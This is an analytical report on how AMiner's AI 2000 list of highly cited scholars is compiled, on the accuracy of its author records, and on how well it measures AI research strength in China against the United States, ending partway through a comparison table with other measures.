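# AMiner data as a measure of Chinese and US progress in AI: uses and limitations

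## What is AMiner, and how does it rank AI scholars?

AMiner is an academic search platform from Tsinghua University in Beijing. It collects scholarly papers and builds a profile of each researcher. Since 2020, its team has published AI 2000, a yearly list of the 100 most-cited scholars in each of 20 sub-fields of artificial intelligence. The list gives each scholar's employer, and therefore a country, so people have used it to compare the AI strength of China and the United States. The value of such a comparison depends a good deal on how the team makes the list.

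The method is a form of bibliometrics, which measures research by counting papers, authors and citations. A citation is a reference from one paper to an earlier one. Researchers mostly cite work they use, so a paper with thousands of citations has probably influenced more people than a paper with three. Citations are only a rough measure of influence, because researchers also cite papers to criticise them or out of habit. Large fields also generate far more citations than small ones, and a new paper has had no time to collect any. Field size and the age of papers matter a lot for AI 2000.

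### From a Tsinghua laboratory to Z.ai

Jie Tang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, founded AMiner. In a conference abstract titled *AMiner*, Tang (2016) wrote that the platform began in 2006 and was the second generation of a system called ArnetMiner. The software extracts researchers' profiles from the web and tries to determine which papers belong to which of several people who share a name, a task called name disambiguation. In 2016 the platform held more than 100 million author profiles and about as many papers. By 9 February 2022, according to AMiner's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it had 331 million papers, 135 million scholars and 1.122 billion citation links. The team gets this material by mining other sources, making agreements with scholars and institutions, and buying rights. Judging by the 2021 edition, AI 2000 uses only about 0.05 percent of the papers, so the size of the database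 does not indicate the quality of the list.

Tang is also the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, which grew out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. The company markets itself overseas as Z.ai, and its official English name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, according to Qi's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale*. Its December 2025 announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange uses the Chinese name Beijing Zhipu Huazhang, which also appears on the closing page of the 2022 AI 2000 report.

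Zhipu's role in the list has grown. AMiner's *AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Award* (2020), the report on the first edition, credits AMiner with the data and Zhipu with technical support, under the names of two Tsinghua research centres. AMiner's *Report of AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Award* (2021) gives similar credits. Zhipu's consulting department did the analysis for AMiner's *Analysis Report Of The World's Most Influential AI Scholar (AI 2000)* (2022), in which the company also presented "AMiner 2.0" as a platform it had built.

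Two University of Hong Kong award notices, *Professor Reynold C.K. Cheng Named to 2025 AI 2000 Global Artificial Intelligence* and *Prof.Reynold Named 2026 AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Honorable Mention in Database*, credit the recent editions to "the AMiner team at Z.AI". Another of the university's notices, *HKU-CDS Professors Named Among World’s Top Scholars* (2025), credits "Tsinghua University's AMiner". AMiner is best described as a platform that Tsinghua researchers created and a team at Z.ai now runs. None of the AI 2000 reports identifies the database's legal owner.

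Z.ai's main business is building AI models. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as a developer of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and its GLM models compete with American ones. So the list's publisher takes part in the competition that people use the list to describe. Tsinghua, where Tang is a professor, is also one of the institutions ranked. The published results hardly favor either Z.ai or Tsinghua, since the United States has about five times as many places as China in the 2022 report. Still, people choose the sub-fields and journals before software produces the ranking, and readers should consider the publisher's position when they assess those choices.

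### The 2021 rules, step by step

The April 2021 report contains the fullest account of the method, and the rules in this part are the rules of that edition.

The compilers first divided AI into 20 sub-fields, using expert advice and the classifications of two international engineering and computing societies (the ACM and the IEEE) and the China Computer Federation. The sub-fields are classic AI, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, robotics, knowledge engineering, speech recognition, data mining, information retrieval and recommendation, databases, human–computer interaction, computer graphics, multimedia, visualization, security and privacy, computer networks, computer systems, theory of computation, chip technology, and the internet of things. Many people would call a good part of this computer science rather than AI, and a specialist in wireless networks can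 make the list without having trained a model.

Next the compilers assigned journals and conferences to each sub-field, starting from the top grade of the China Computer Federation's directory and the ACM's classification. Machine learning has four: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Speech recognition has one conference, and chip technology has six. The 2021 report gives a total of 49, but its table lists only 48. The missing one is almost certainly AAAI, one of the two large general AI conferences. The 2020 table lists 43, including AAAI, and the 2021 table adds six, which makes 49 if AAAI stayed in. The 2022 report also still labels classic AI with the names of both conferences. The omission looks like a slip in the table that didn't affect the ranking.

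The 49 journals and conferences yielded 178,254 papers from 2011 to 2020, with 204,483 authors as candidates. The author total is the sum of the candidates in the 20 sub-fields, so someone who published in both machine learning and computer vision is counted twice. The compilers then took each paper's citations from Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work, as of 29 March 2021.

Most AI papers have several authors, and the compilers divide the citations among them by position. A sole author gets everything. For a paper with n authors, where n is more than 1, the formula starts from a divisor:

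S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n−1) + 1/2

Author number k receives a share of (1/k)/S, where S scales the shares so that they add up to 100 percent. The last author instead receives (1/2)/S, the same share as the second author.

With five authors, S = 1 + 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.25 + 0.5, or about 2.583. The shares come out as follows:

| Position | Calculation | Share of the citations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 / 2.583 | 38.7% |
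| Second | 0.5 / 2.583 | 19.4% |
| Third | 0.333 / 2.583 | 12.9% |
| Fourth | 0.25 / 2.583 | 9.7% |
| Fifth (last) | 0.5 / 2.583 | 19.4% |

If the paper has 1,000 citations, the first author gets credit for about 387 of them and the fourth for about 97. Longer author lists reduce the credit of middle authors most. On a ten-author paper, the first author still gets 30 percent of the credit, while the ninth gets 3.3 percent.

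The compilers do not explain why they chose these weights, but they fit a common custom in computer science of listing the person who did most of the work first and the head of the laboratory last. The weights fit other customs badly. Theoretical computer scientists, for example, usually list their names alphabetically, so their surnames affect how much credit the formula gives them.

AMiner presumably ranks scholars in each sub-field by the sum of their weighted citations, although the 2021 report gives only the weights and doesn't describe this last step. The top ten in each sub-field are named Most Influential Scholars, and the next 90 receive honourable mentions. Across 20 sub-fields, this makes 2,000 entries.

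One scholar can fill several of AMiner's 2,000 entries. In 2021 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio filled five, and 278 scholars appeared in more than one sub-field. After removing duplicates, the compilers counted 1,651 individuals that year. In 2022 the 2,000 entries went to 1,898 individuals, so repeat entries fell from 349 to 102, a drop the 2022 report doesn't explain. AMiner calculated national shares in 2020 from about 1,840 individuals, but the 2021 and 2022 reports use the 2,000 entries, so the 2020 percentages are not directly comparable with later ones.

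### Equal quotas and old papers

AMiner gives every sub-field 100 places, whatever its size. In 2021, machine learning had 21,646 candidates, and about 0.5 percent of them got in. The rate was about the same in computer vision, robotics and information retrieval. It was 5.6 percent in theory of computation and 7.9 percent in computer systems, which had 1,259 candidates. These rates somewhat exaggerate the difference in difficulty, because anyone with a single paper in the right venue counts as a candidate, including students who published once and left. But that probably doesn't explain all of the roughly seventeenfold gap between machine learning and computer systems.

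Citations are spread even less evenly across fields than candidates are. AMiner's 2021 totals for the listed scholars range from about 2.5 million citations in computer vision to about 48,000 in knowledge engineering. Computer vision, machine learning and natural language processing together account for about two thirds of the citations in those totals and 31 percent of the papers that the compilers considered, but they get 15 percent of the places on the list.

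There is a decent argument for equal quotas, since without them the list would consist largely of vision and machine-learning researchers, and a leading database specialist would have no chance. This seems fair for a prize but is awkward for comparing countries, because a country gets no credit for depth beyond the hundredth place, even in the most crowded sub-fields. The 150th-best machine-learning researcher adds nothing to a country's total, while the 90th-best in knowledge engineering adds one.

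The ten-year window gives older papers a large advantage, because the published formula doesn't correct for age. A paper from early 2011 had ten years to gather citations before the cut-off in March 2021, while one from December 2020 had less than four months. In the 2021 ranking for machine learning, for example, Ilya Sutskever came first, Geoffrey Hinton third and Alex Krizhevsky fifth. The three wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning.

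AI 2000 is therefore a lagging measure. If a country's research improves sharply, the list will show the improvement only after the new papers have collected citations and the older ones have dropped out of the window. Moves between countries show up sooner, because the compilers map scholars by their current employer. If a researcher moves from California to Beijing, the next edition will count them and their decade of citations under China.

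### What has changed since 2021

The ranking's basic design has stayed the same. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University's notice *2024 AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Honorable Mention* describes a ranking by citations to papers from each sub-field's leading journals and conferences over the past decade. *Prof. Dr. Sören Auer Remains One of the Most Influential AI Researchers*, from the German research centre L3S, reports the same division into ten winners and 90 honourable mentions for 2025. The 2026 edition again has 20 sub-fields with 100 places each.

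The window has moved forward each year, and the set of journals and conferences has also changed. In the table below, the 2020 figures come from PR Newswire's *The AMiner Academic Search System Provides Data Support* (2020), the 2021 figures from AMiner's report, and the 2025 and 2026 figures from the University of Hong Kong's award notices.

| Edition | Papers from | Journals and conferences | Papers | Candidates |
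|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2009–2019 | 43 | 140,377 | 250,669 |
| 2021 | 2011–2020 | 49 | 178,254 | 204,483 |
| 2025 | 2015–2024 | 44 | 258,760 | 293,909 |
| 2026 | 2016–2025 | 48 | 291,877 | 457,356 |

The candidate counts in the last column change oddly. Between 2020 and 2021, the number of papers rose by 27 percent while the number of candidates fell by 18 percent. Between 2025 and 2026, papers rose by 13 percent and candidates by 56 percent. New conferences with long author lists might explain part of the 56 percent rise, but a change in how AMiner counts authors or tells them apart seems at least as likely. Either way, the column is not a reliable measure of growth in the world's AI workforce, or of whether getting onto the list has become harder.

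The changes in journals and conferences matter more for the ranking. The notices for 2025 and 2026 give only the totals, so it is unclear which journals and conferences AMiner dropped after 2021 and which it added for 2026. When AMiner adds or drops a conference, a researcher can gain or lose a place and a country's total can shift, even if no one's work has changed.

The author weights are the least certain part of the ranking method. The 2020 report contains no formula, and the Hong Kong notices for 2025 and 2026 do not mention author order. The 2021 formula is documented only for that year. AMiner may well have kept it, but applying it to a later edition means assuming that it did.

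## Who has used AMiner to compare China and the United States?

Most comparisons of China and the United States that use AMiner data come from AMiner's own team. The team published national totals for the 2020, 2021 and 2022 editions of AI 2000 and drew conclusions from them about the two countries' strength in AI. Newspapers and universities then repeated the results. Independent researchers seem to have rarely used AMiner for this comparison, and American think tanks appear to have mostly used other methods.

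### The national totals

AMiner assigns scholars to the country where they now work, and it includes Hong Kong in China. PR Newswire reported that Qiang Yang, who ranked first in classic AI in 2020, was a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. AMiner listed him under China. The totals below come from each edition's report.

| Edition | US entries | US share | Chinese entries | Chinese share | US entries per Chinese entry |
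|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,244 | 62.2% | 196 | 9.8% | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 1,163 | 58.2% | 223 | 11.2% | 5.2 |
| 2022 | 1,146 | 57.3% | 232 | 11.6% | 4.9 |

AMiner compared the three years in a chart in its 2022 report. The figures for 2021 are almost the same as in the table (1,164 and 222), but the American figure for 2020 is 1,123 instead of 1,244. The lower number is probably a count of people, since AMiner counted 1,125 American individuals in its 2020 report and gave 1,126 in the press announcement. China's 196 is a count of entries, so the chart seems to mix the two. AMiner used the right number a year earlier, when its 2021 report put the American decline at 6.5 percent, which is correct only if the 2020 figure is 1,244.

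American entries fell by 8 percent between 2020 and 2022, while Chinese entries rose by 18 percent. Because of the slip, AMiner wrote in 2022 that American entries had grown by about 1 percent a year since 2020.

This may reflect China catching up, but the figures for single institutions change more from year to year than researchers' careers do. Google had 185 entries in 2020, 135 in 2021 and 181 in 2022. Tsinghua fell from 39 entries in 2021 to 20 in 2022, and ten of its scholars in 2022 were new, so at most about ten of the previous year's entries can have remained. Each edition covers ten years of papers and shares about nine of them with the edition before, so turnover on this scale probably has more to do with how AMiner matched papers and employers, or with changes in the rules, than with anyone's research.

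China's gain of ten entries in 2022 means little against that background. The United States lost almost 100 entries over two years, which is harder to dismiss, but most of that loss came between 2020 and 2021, when AMiner also added several journals and conferences.

The 2022 breakdown is the latest one found for this report, although AMiner has published several editions since. The claim that the United States has five times as many top AI scholars as China relies on a figure from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out.

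### Where China's entries are

AMiner's 2022 report also has a chart of entries by sub-field. The chart's numbers add up exactly to the national totals, so readers can regroup them.

| Sub-field | US entries | Chinese entries |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 59 | 5 |
| Computer vision | 65 | 14 |
| Natural language processing | 77 | 6 |
| Classic AI | 42 | 32 |
| Multimedia | 31 | 36 |
| Internet of things | 26 | 29 |
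| The other 14 sub-fields | 846 | 110 |
| Total | 1,146 | 232 |

Classic AI, multimedia and the internet of things account for 97 of China's 232 entries. The two countries are almost level in these three sub-fields, with 99 entries for the United States. In the other 17, the United States leads by 1,047 to 135, or nearly 8 to 1. The overall ratio of 5 to 1 averages over this difference, and it depends on AMiner's equal quotas for sub-fields.

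Machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing are the sub-fields closest to today's chatbots and image generators. Together they have 201 American entries and 25 Chinese ones, about 8 to 1. The gap is even wider for citations in machine learning. In the 2021 edition, AMiner counted about 1.62 million for the listed American scholars and about 57,000 for the Chinese ones, a ratio of 29 to 1. In computer vision, the American citation total was only two to three times China's.

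The 8 to 1 American lead in core AI research depends heavily on leaving out "classic AI". AMiner's category of that name covers AAAI and IJCAI, two general conferences that publish a great deal of machine learning, although the name suggests older, rule-based AI. Its top scholar in 2021 was Christian Szegedy of Google, who is best known for image-recognition networks. If classic AI is added to the other three, the American lead drops to 243 against 57, a little over 4 to 1.

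China's other gaps matter less for advanced AI systems. AMiner listed 11 sub-fields in which China had fewer than ten entries and described its top talent there as rather weak. These include theory of computation and human–computer interaction, which had one Chinese entry each and which few people would use to judge a country's ability to build a language model.

The American lead was also larger at the very top, at least in 2020. The appendix to AMiner's report for that year lists the top ten researchers in each sub-field, which comes to 206 entries with ties. Of these, 135 were for researchers working in the United States and 17 for researchers working in China, again about 8 to 1. Nine of the 17 were in classic AI and computer vision, and none were in machine learning or natural language processing. One of the 17 was AMiner's founder, Jie Tang, who ranked ninth in data mining.

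Computer vision also shows how much the comparison depends on counting researchers by workplace. Four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing wrote the 2015 paper on ResNet, an image-recognition network that became one of the most cited papers in any science. By the 2021 edition, Kaiming He had moved to Facebook, and he ranked first in computer vision and counted toward the US total. His three co-authors ranked third, fourth and fifth and counted toward China's.

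### Ethnic Chinese scholars

AMiner counted 628 entries for ethnic Chinese scholars in 2022, or 31 percent of the list. The Chinese word it used, *huaren*, covers people of Chinese descent whatever their nationality. Of these entries, 49 percent were for scholars in the United States and 37 percent for scholars in China. Most of the rest were for scholars in Singapore, Britain, Canada and other countries.

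That is about 308 entries in the United States and 232 in China, so ethnic Chinese scholars filled about 27 percent of all US entries. The US number is about a third higher than the Chinese one. AMiner wrote that the United States employed 12 percent more of these scholars than China did, but 12 is the gap in percentage points.

The total rose from 553 in 2021 to 628 in 2022. China's total rose by only about ten, so most of the new entries were people working abroad.

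These figures are rough. AMiner counts all 232 entries in China as ethnic Chinese, so it either found no one of another background working there or assumed there was no one. It doesn't explain how it identified ethnic Chinese scholars. Names are the obvious method, but they can't distinguish someone who grew up in Chengdu from someone born in California. The count therefore doesn't show how many of these scholars studied in China and then left. Answering that requires a count by origin, like the one by the think tank MacroPolo.

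Even so, the broad finding is probably right. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) also concluded that American strength in AI has lasted and that it depends on Chinese talent.

### What AMiner concluded

AMiner summed up the 2022 results as "one superpower, one strong power", meaning the United States and China respectively. It expected the American lead to last for a considerable time. It also wrote that China was progressing steadily and that ethnic Chinese scholars were a precious resource for the country.

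The two earlier reports end with a more urgent message. AMiner wrote in 2020 that China was second but far behind the United States and urgently needed to build up its AI workforce. The 2021 report repeats this in nearly identical words.

A large American lead is somewhat more credible when a Chinese publisher reports it, but people who sell or promote talent data also have some reason to call talent a national problem. The cover of the 2020 report names as its strategic partner a talent exchange centre under Beijing's science and technology commission. By 2022, Zhipu's consulting department, which wrote the analysis, was offering clients intelligence about scientific talent. The Tsinghua research centre behind the list also published Tsinghua University's *Report of Smart Talent Development* (2021), which recommends big data and AI as tools for managing talent and uses the AI field as its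 example. These interests don't make the totals wrong, but they help explain why the reports draw the lesson they do.

Both reports also chart each country's "research heat", which rises with the number of papers it publishes in the leading journals and conferences. The United States came first in 2020. A year later AMiner put China first and wrote that it had overtaken the United States in recent years. A country can lead in new papers and still be far behind in highly cited scholars, because citations accumulate over a decade or because its papers attract fewer readers. AMiner's totals can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

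### Use by researchers and think tanks

*Science behind AI* (2020), an article in *Scientometrics*, is the most substantial scholarly use of AMiner data to compare China and the United States. Yuan, Shao and colleagues studied how AI research topics, careers and collaborations had changed over time. They found that the United States had the most distinguished AI scientists and attracted the most talent from elsewhere, while developing countries had a growing brain drain. Unlike the AI 2000 reports, the article was peer reviewed, but it is still partly the AMiner team's own work, since Jie Tang was its corresponding author and its online demonstrations are on AMiner's website.

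Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, cite that article in their review of earlier work for its findings on the movement of scientists, among other things. They summarise it as showing that AI scientists were more likely to leave China than to move there, compared with the pattern for the United States. They used other sources for their own comparison, namely DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, and Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers. They found that China published more AI papers than the United States but did worse on measures of quality. They also found that China's choice of research topics had trailed the American one, but that the lag had disappeared by 2018.

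This agrees reasonably well with AMiner's picture of China as strong in volume and weaker in influence. The agreement isn't fully independent, because one of Min and colleagues' quality measures counts papers in the top grade of the China Computer Federation's directory, which is also where AMiner starts when choosing journals and conferences.

Think tanks appear to have made little use of AMiner. The nearest American equivalent to AI 2000 is *Voices of Innovation*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It used researchers' papers and careers to identify the leading AI researchers working in the United States from 2010 to 2021, including the 100 most published and the 100 most cited. It also examined where they came from, where they had studied and whether they had stayed. Another CSET brief compared China and the United States by highly cited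 papers and papers at top AI conferences, and found China increasingly competitive on the first measure.

The questions in *Voices of Innovation* suggest why AI 2000 is of limited use to such analysts. American policy debates are largely about immigration and retention, and a list of current employers shows little about either.

### Press coverage and university announcements

Most of the other mentions of AI 2000 trace back to AMiner's own publicity. The headline of AMiner's English-language press release, *The Release of 2021 AI Most Influential Scholar (2000 Scholars) Annual List* (2021), puts the United States in the lead, "Closely Followed by China and Germany". The list has 1,163 American entries and 223 Chinese ones, so "closely" is wrong. *The Release Of 2021 AI Most Influential Scholar (2000 Scholars) Annual List* (2021), on the New Zealand news site Scoop, reprints the release under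 the same headline. Reprints like this add no evidence, although they appear in search results as if they were separate sources.

The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Nghệ An reported the same results more accurately. Its 2021 article *China announces that the US has the most influential scholars* said that the United States had nearly 58 percent of the list and called this absolute dominance. The article credits the ranking to Tsinghua University, but the headline presents it as an announcement by China, which makes it sound like an official admission.

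Universities use the list to congratulate their staff. Xi'an Jiaotong University (XJTU 2020) announced that two of its deans were on the first edition. HKUST's *CSE Faculty Recognized as AI 2000 Most Influential Scholars Honorable Mention* names seven computer scientists in Hong Kong for 2021, and the University of Technology Sydney announced that AMiner had ranked two of its researchers 26th and 38th in the world in classic AI. These notices are good evidence that universities value the award, but they don't compare countries, and a university has no reason to publish a notice when its staff drop off the list.

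Another list, which should not be confused with AI 2000, gives almost the opposite result. Peng's *South China Morning Post* article, *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists*, reported on a top 100 compiled by the Shenzhen company Dongbi Data and a United Nations industrial development office in China. Half of the scientists worked in China, and another ten were of Chinese origin and worked in the United States. AMiner's list gave China less than an eighth of its places in 2022. The two lists differ in size and in how their compilers chose the names, so the contrast between them does not measure how far China has advanced.

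## How accurate and complete are AMiner's records?

A scholar is chosen for the AI 2000 list based on the papers AMiner has matched to their name, and is counted toward a country based on the employer in their profile. Both kinds of record contain errors, but these are very unlikely to explain a five-to-one American lead.

### Why shared names cause errors

English-language papers usually print Chinese names in pinyin, the standard romanisation, without characters or tone marks, so many different names look the same. *Web-Scale Academic Name Disambiguation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in January 2023 AMiner had more than 10,000 authors called "Yang Yang", and that about 10 percent of all names on the platform belonged to more than 100 authors each.

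A database can merge several people with such names into one profile, which then has too many papers and citations, or split one person across several profiles that each have too few. *LEAD* (2025), a paper on name disambiguation, points out that splits also happen when people change employers or spell their names in more than one way.

Chen and colleagues found both mistakes in three AMiner profiles of computer scientists called Yang Yang. The software had assigned a paper by the Yang Yang at Tsinghua to a namesake at an American university, because both had written papers with the same colleague. This shifted the paper's citations from China to the United States. The software had also created separate profiles for the same Yang Yang at Tsinghua and, after a move, at Zhejiang University, which split that scholar's citations between two profiles.

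Rankings that don't separate researchers who share a name give absurd results. In *The myth of the academic superstar*, Harzing (2026) examined a ranking of highly cited researchers from the Web of Science, a commercial database of papers. The most productive name, Y Wang, was credited with about 40 articles a day. Of the 100 most productive names, 92 were of Chinese origin.

AMiner does far better than that, but even databases that try to separate namesakes have more trouble with Chinese researchers than with American ones. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) checked the author identifiers of Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science, for 900 researchers from each country. They found 40 identifiers that covered more than one Chinese researcher and five that covered more than one American.

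### How AMiner sorts papers

In 2018, AMiner's team described its system for telling apart researchers who share a name. The software collects every paper under a given name and turns each one into a list of numbers, based on its title, abstract, co-authors, journal and affiliations. The team trains the software on examples labelled by people, so that papers by the same person get similar numbers. The software then looks for unusual features that papers share, estimates how many people share the name, and groups the papers into that many profiles.

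A full round of sorting papers into author profiles takes weeks, and AMiner receives more than 500,000 new papers a month. The software therefore adds each new paper to the best-matching existing profile immediately, and the next full round can correct the choice. Users and professional annotators can also add or remove papers, and split or merge profiles.

*Name Disambiguation in AMiner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested how well the software sorts papers into author profiles, using 100 names shared by 12,798 authors. Of the pairs of papers that the software put in the same profile, 78 percent had the same author (precision). It put together 63 percent of the pairs that belonged together (recall). The combined score, called F1, was 68 out of 100, and ranged from 32 for the name Min Zheng to 95 for Kexin Xu. These scores are somewhat inflated because the test gave the software the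 true number of people behind each name.

The team has since improved its methods considerably. In *CONNA* (2019), Chen, Zhang and colleagues addressed the common case where a new paper's author has no profile yet. Their software picks the most likely candidate, then decides whether to accept that person or leave the paper for a new profile. In tests with 20 candidates per paper, it ranked the right person first 91 percent of the time. AMiner now uses this approach and periodically checks old profiles.

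The 2023 paper that counted the Yang Yangs also introduced WhoIsWho, a test set of more than a million papers that annotators sorted by hand. The best method for grouping papers from scratch scored 89, while a method that matches the description of the 2018 system scored 63. The best method for assigning new papers scored 94. AMiner uses that method for new papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. In a manual check of 100 live assignments, 90 were correct.

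Papers outside WhoIsWho are often harder to sort by author than those in it, because its annotators preferred papers with plenty of information. Almost half of AMiner's new papers have no affiliations. When Chen and colleagues removed either the affiliations or the keywords from the test papers, the grouping score fell by 9 to 11 points.

To find errors in old profiles, the team compares AMiner with other databases. In *OAG-Bench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at papers that AMiner and the bibliography DBLP had assigned to different people. AMiner was wrong in more than 30 percent of these cases. Experts then checked every paper in the 1,691 AMiner profiles with a confirmed error and found that 11.3 percent of the assignments were wrong. The average profile is presumably more accurate, since the team chose these profiles because they contained mistakes.

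*Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMiner and Microsoft Academic Graph disagree on about 10 percent of assignments of papers to authors. A disagreement doesn't show which database is wrong, so the researchers trained a language model to identify the correct assignments. AMiner uses the model to help people check its records.

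All these results come from AMiner's own team, which has been open about its errors. But the team's influence on the field makes outside checks harder to find. Most of the data that researchers use to test name disambiguation derives from AMiner, according to the review *Recent Developments in Deep Learning-based Author Name Disambiguation* (2025).

### An independent test on 825 Chinese scientists

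The best outside evidence comes from Shi, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Research on the Applicability of Author Identifiers in Scientific Paper Databases*. They started with reliable publication lists, taken mostly from personal homepages and Google Scholar, for 825 Chinese scientists. The scientists had finished their doctorates between 1997 and 2014, 65 percent of them in the United States. By 2019, 49 percent worked at academic institutions in mainland China and 42 percent in the United States.

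The researchers looked up each scientist in five databases and compared the papers they found with the reliable lists. The databases were AMiner, the Web of Science, the commercial database Scopus, the open database OpenAlex (which the Stanford AI Index uses) and ORCID, a register in which researchers maintain their own records.

| Database | Scientists found | Precision | Recall | Combined score (F1) |
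|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus | 98.5% | 83.1% | 87.4% | 85.2% |
| ORCID | 48.7% | 82.6% | about 73% | 77–78% |
| AMiner | over 91% | 73.6% | about 73% | about 73% |
| Web of Science | over 91% | 63.5% | about 73% | about 68% |
| OpenAlex | 96.7% | 39.7% | about 73% | 51.2% |

The combined scores for ORCID, AMiner and the Web of Science are calculated from the other two columns. The English version of the study is a machine translation, and its formulas for precision and recall look swapped, because they contradict the definitions in the text. The table uses the text's definitions, which also fit the study's finding that AMiner lists slightly too few papers per scientist. This happens when a database's recall is lower than its precision. AMiner's precision and recall are nearly equal, so swapping them would make little difference. Anyone quoting OpenAlex's precision should check the Chinese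 original.

About a quarter of the papers in these scientists' AMiner profiles were by other people, and about a quarter of the scientists' own papers were missing. The two errors nearly cancel out in paper counts, so AMiner's totals look more accurate than its profiles are.

Chinese names probably explain much of the problem. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Aman of 193 winners of Germany's Leibniz Prize, in which Scopus had a recall of 97 percent and a precision of 100 percent. For the Chinese scientists, its recall was 87 percent and its precision was 83 percent. All the databases except OpenAlex also did substantially worse in information science than in other fields, which is a problem for anyone using them to study AI.

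The part of the study most relevant to comparing countries used each database to repeat an earlier analysis by Shi, Liu and Wang, which examined whether young scientists who returned to China published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad. With the reliable lists, the estimated effect of returning was 0.210. AMiner's data inflated the estimate by 85 percent, to about 0.39. The Web of Science inflated it by 55 percent and Scopus by 99 percent. With ORCID and OpenAlex, the effect was not statistically significant.

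Scopus had the most accurate records and still gave the most inflated estimate. High average accuracy therefore doesn't make a comparison between countries reliable if the errors differ between the groups. AMiner was slightly more accurate for scientists working in mainland China than for those elsewhere, so better records after a move may account for part of the apparent gain from returning.

The study doesn't show that AMiner exaggerates China's strength. It included only scientists from China, whereas ethnic Chinese scholars fill only about 27 percent of the American entries in AI 2000. AMiner's records are probably better for the rest, whose names are mostly less ambiguous. The study also covered mostly young scientists and only journal papers, while AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

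### Are the records of famous scholars better?

Error rates for ordinary scientists may be a poor guide to the accuracy of AI 2000, which is a short list of famous ones. Well-known researchers are more likely to have corrected their own profiles, and WhoIsWho chose authors for its test set on that assumption. A team can also check 2,000 entries by hand, which it could never do for more than 130 million profiles. And since AI 2000 counts papers only from selected journals and conferences, a medical paper wrongly listed in a computer scientist's profile doesn't affect the ranking.

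However, one misplaced paper with 20,000 citations could decide whether someone makes the list, and two machine-learning researchers with the same name publish at the same conferences. AMiner's 2021 report describes generating the list with an algorithm but doesn't mention a manual check. The report's appendix, which names the top ten scholars in each sub-field, suggests that nobody checked it very carefully.

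The appendix lists Jure Leskovec of Stanford under the United States in data mining but under Japan in information retrieval. It places ChengXiang Zhai, who ranked first in information retrieval, in Qatar, while another table in the same report places him at the University of Illinois. It lists Jon Kleinberg of Cornell in Singapore, and Bruce Croft of the University of Massachusetts as a woman in South Korea. At least seven of the ten countries it gives for information retrieval are wrong.

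So many errors in one sub-field seem more likely to come from a misaligned spreadsheet column than from seven separate bad profiles. If so, the national totals could still be right, because each country would appear the correct number of times, but next to the wrong people. AMiner has not published how it calculated the totals, so the effect on them is unknown.

In its 2022 report, AMiner labels DeepMind, which had 32 entries, as an American institution. DeepMind belongs to an American company but has its headquarters in London. AMiner also counts a researcher at Alibaba's American subsidiary among the Chinese company's new scholars. The report doesn't show whether the national totals follow these labels or where each person works.

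The DeepMind label makes little difference to the comparison with China. Even if all 32 entries were wrongly counted as American, removing them would only lower the ratio of American to Chinese entries from 4.9 to 4.8. The two countries would be tied in 2022 only if AMiner had counted 457 Chinese entries as American. Errors on that scale are hard to believe, even given what the appendix shows.

### What the records leave out

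AMiner's database and the AI 2000 list have different gaps. The database includes arXiv papers, for example, but the list counts them only if one of the selected journals or conferences also publishes them.

Chinese-language papers are the most obvious gap. The 2021 list used only international journals and conferences, and the main sources AMiner's team named in 2018, such as DBLP and the ACM Digital Library, contain mostly English-language work. Leaving out Chinese-language papers understates China's research output, but it probably has little effect on the list itself, because China's leading AI researchers publish their most important work in English.

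AMiner may also be slow to credit new papers to their authors. WhoIsWho contains fewer papers from around 2022 than from around 2010, although researchers published far more in 2022, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the system may not assign the latest papers in time. Any such delay would understate China's progress more than that of the United States, because a larger share of China's strong AI papers is recent.

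Omitting preprints and company technical reports probably made the United States look weaker in the early editions of AI 2000. OpenAI, for example, described its language model GPT-2 in a 2019 report on its own website, and citations of that report did not count for its authors in AI 2000. It is less clear now which country the omission puts at a disadvantage, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also describe their main models in technical reports.

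No database of papers includes work that companies never publish. This probably understates US progress, because the leading American companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it, while DeepSeek has published much more about its models. The list covers ten years, so older papers hide part of this loss for a while. Secret work in Chinese companies and government laboratories would have the opposite effect, and outsiders can't measure how much of it there is.

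## How does AMiner compare with the Stanford AI Index and MacroPolo, and do citations show capability?

The American lead of about five to one in AI 2000 is larger than most other comparisons have found, and some now put China ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly survey, counts papers and citations. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) follows authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS from their first degree to their current job. MacroPolo has since closed, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, continues its series.

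| Source | What it counts | How it assigns a country | Period | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMiner's AI 2000 | Entries for highly cited scholars | Current employer | 2022 edition | 57.3% | 11.6% |
| MacroPolo | Sample of NeurIPS authors | Current employer | 2019, 2022 | 59%, 42% | 11%, 28% |
| MacroPolo | Sample of NeurIPS authors | First degree | 2019, 2022 | 20%, 18% | 29%, 47% |
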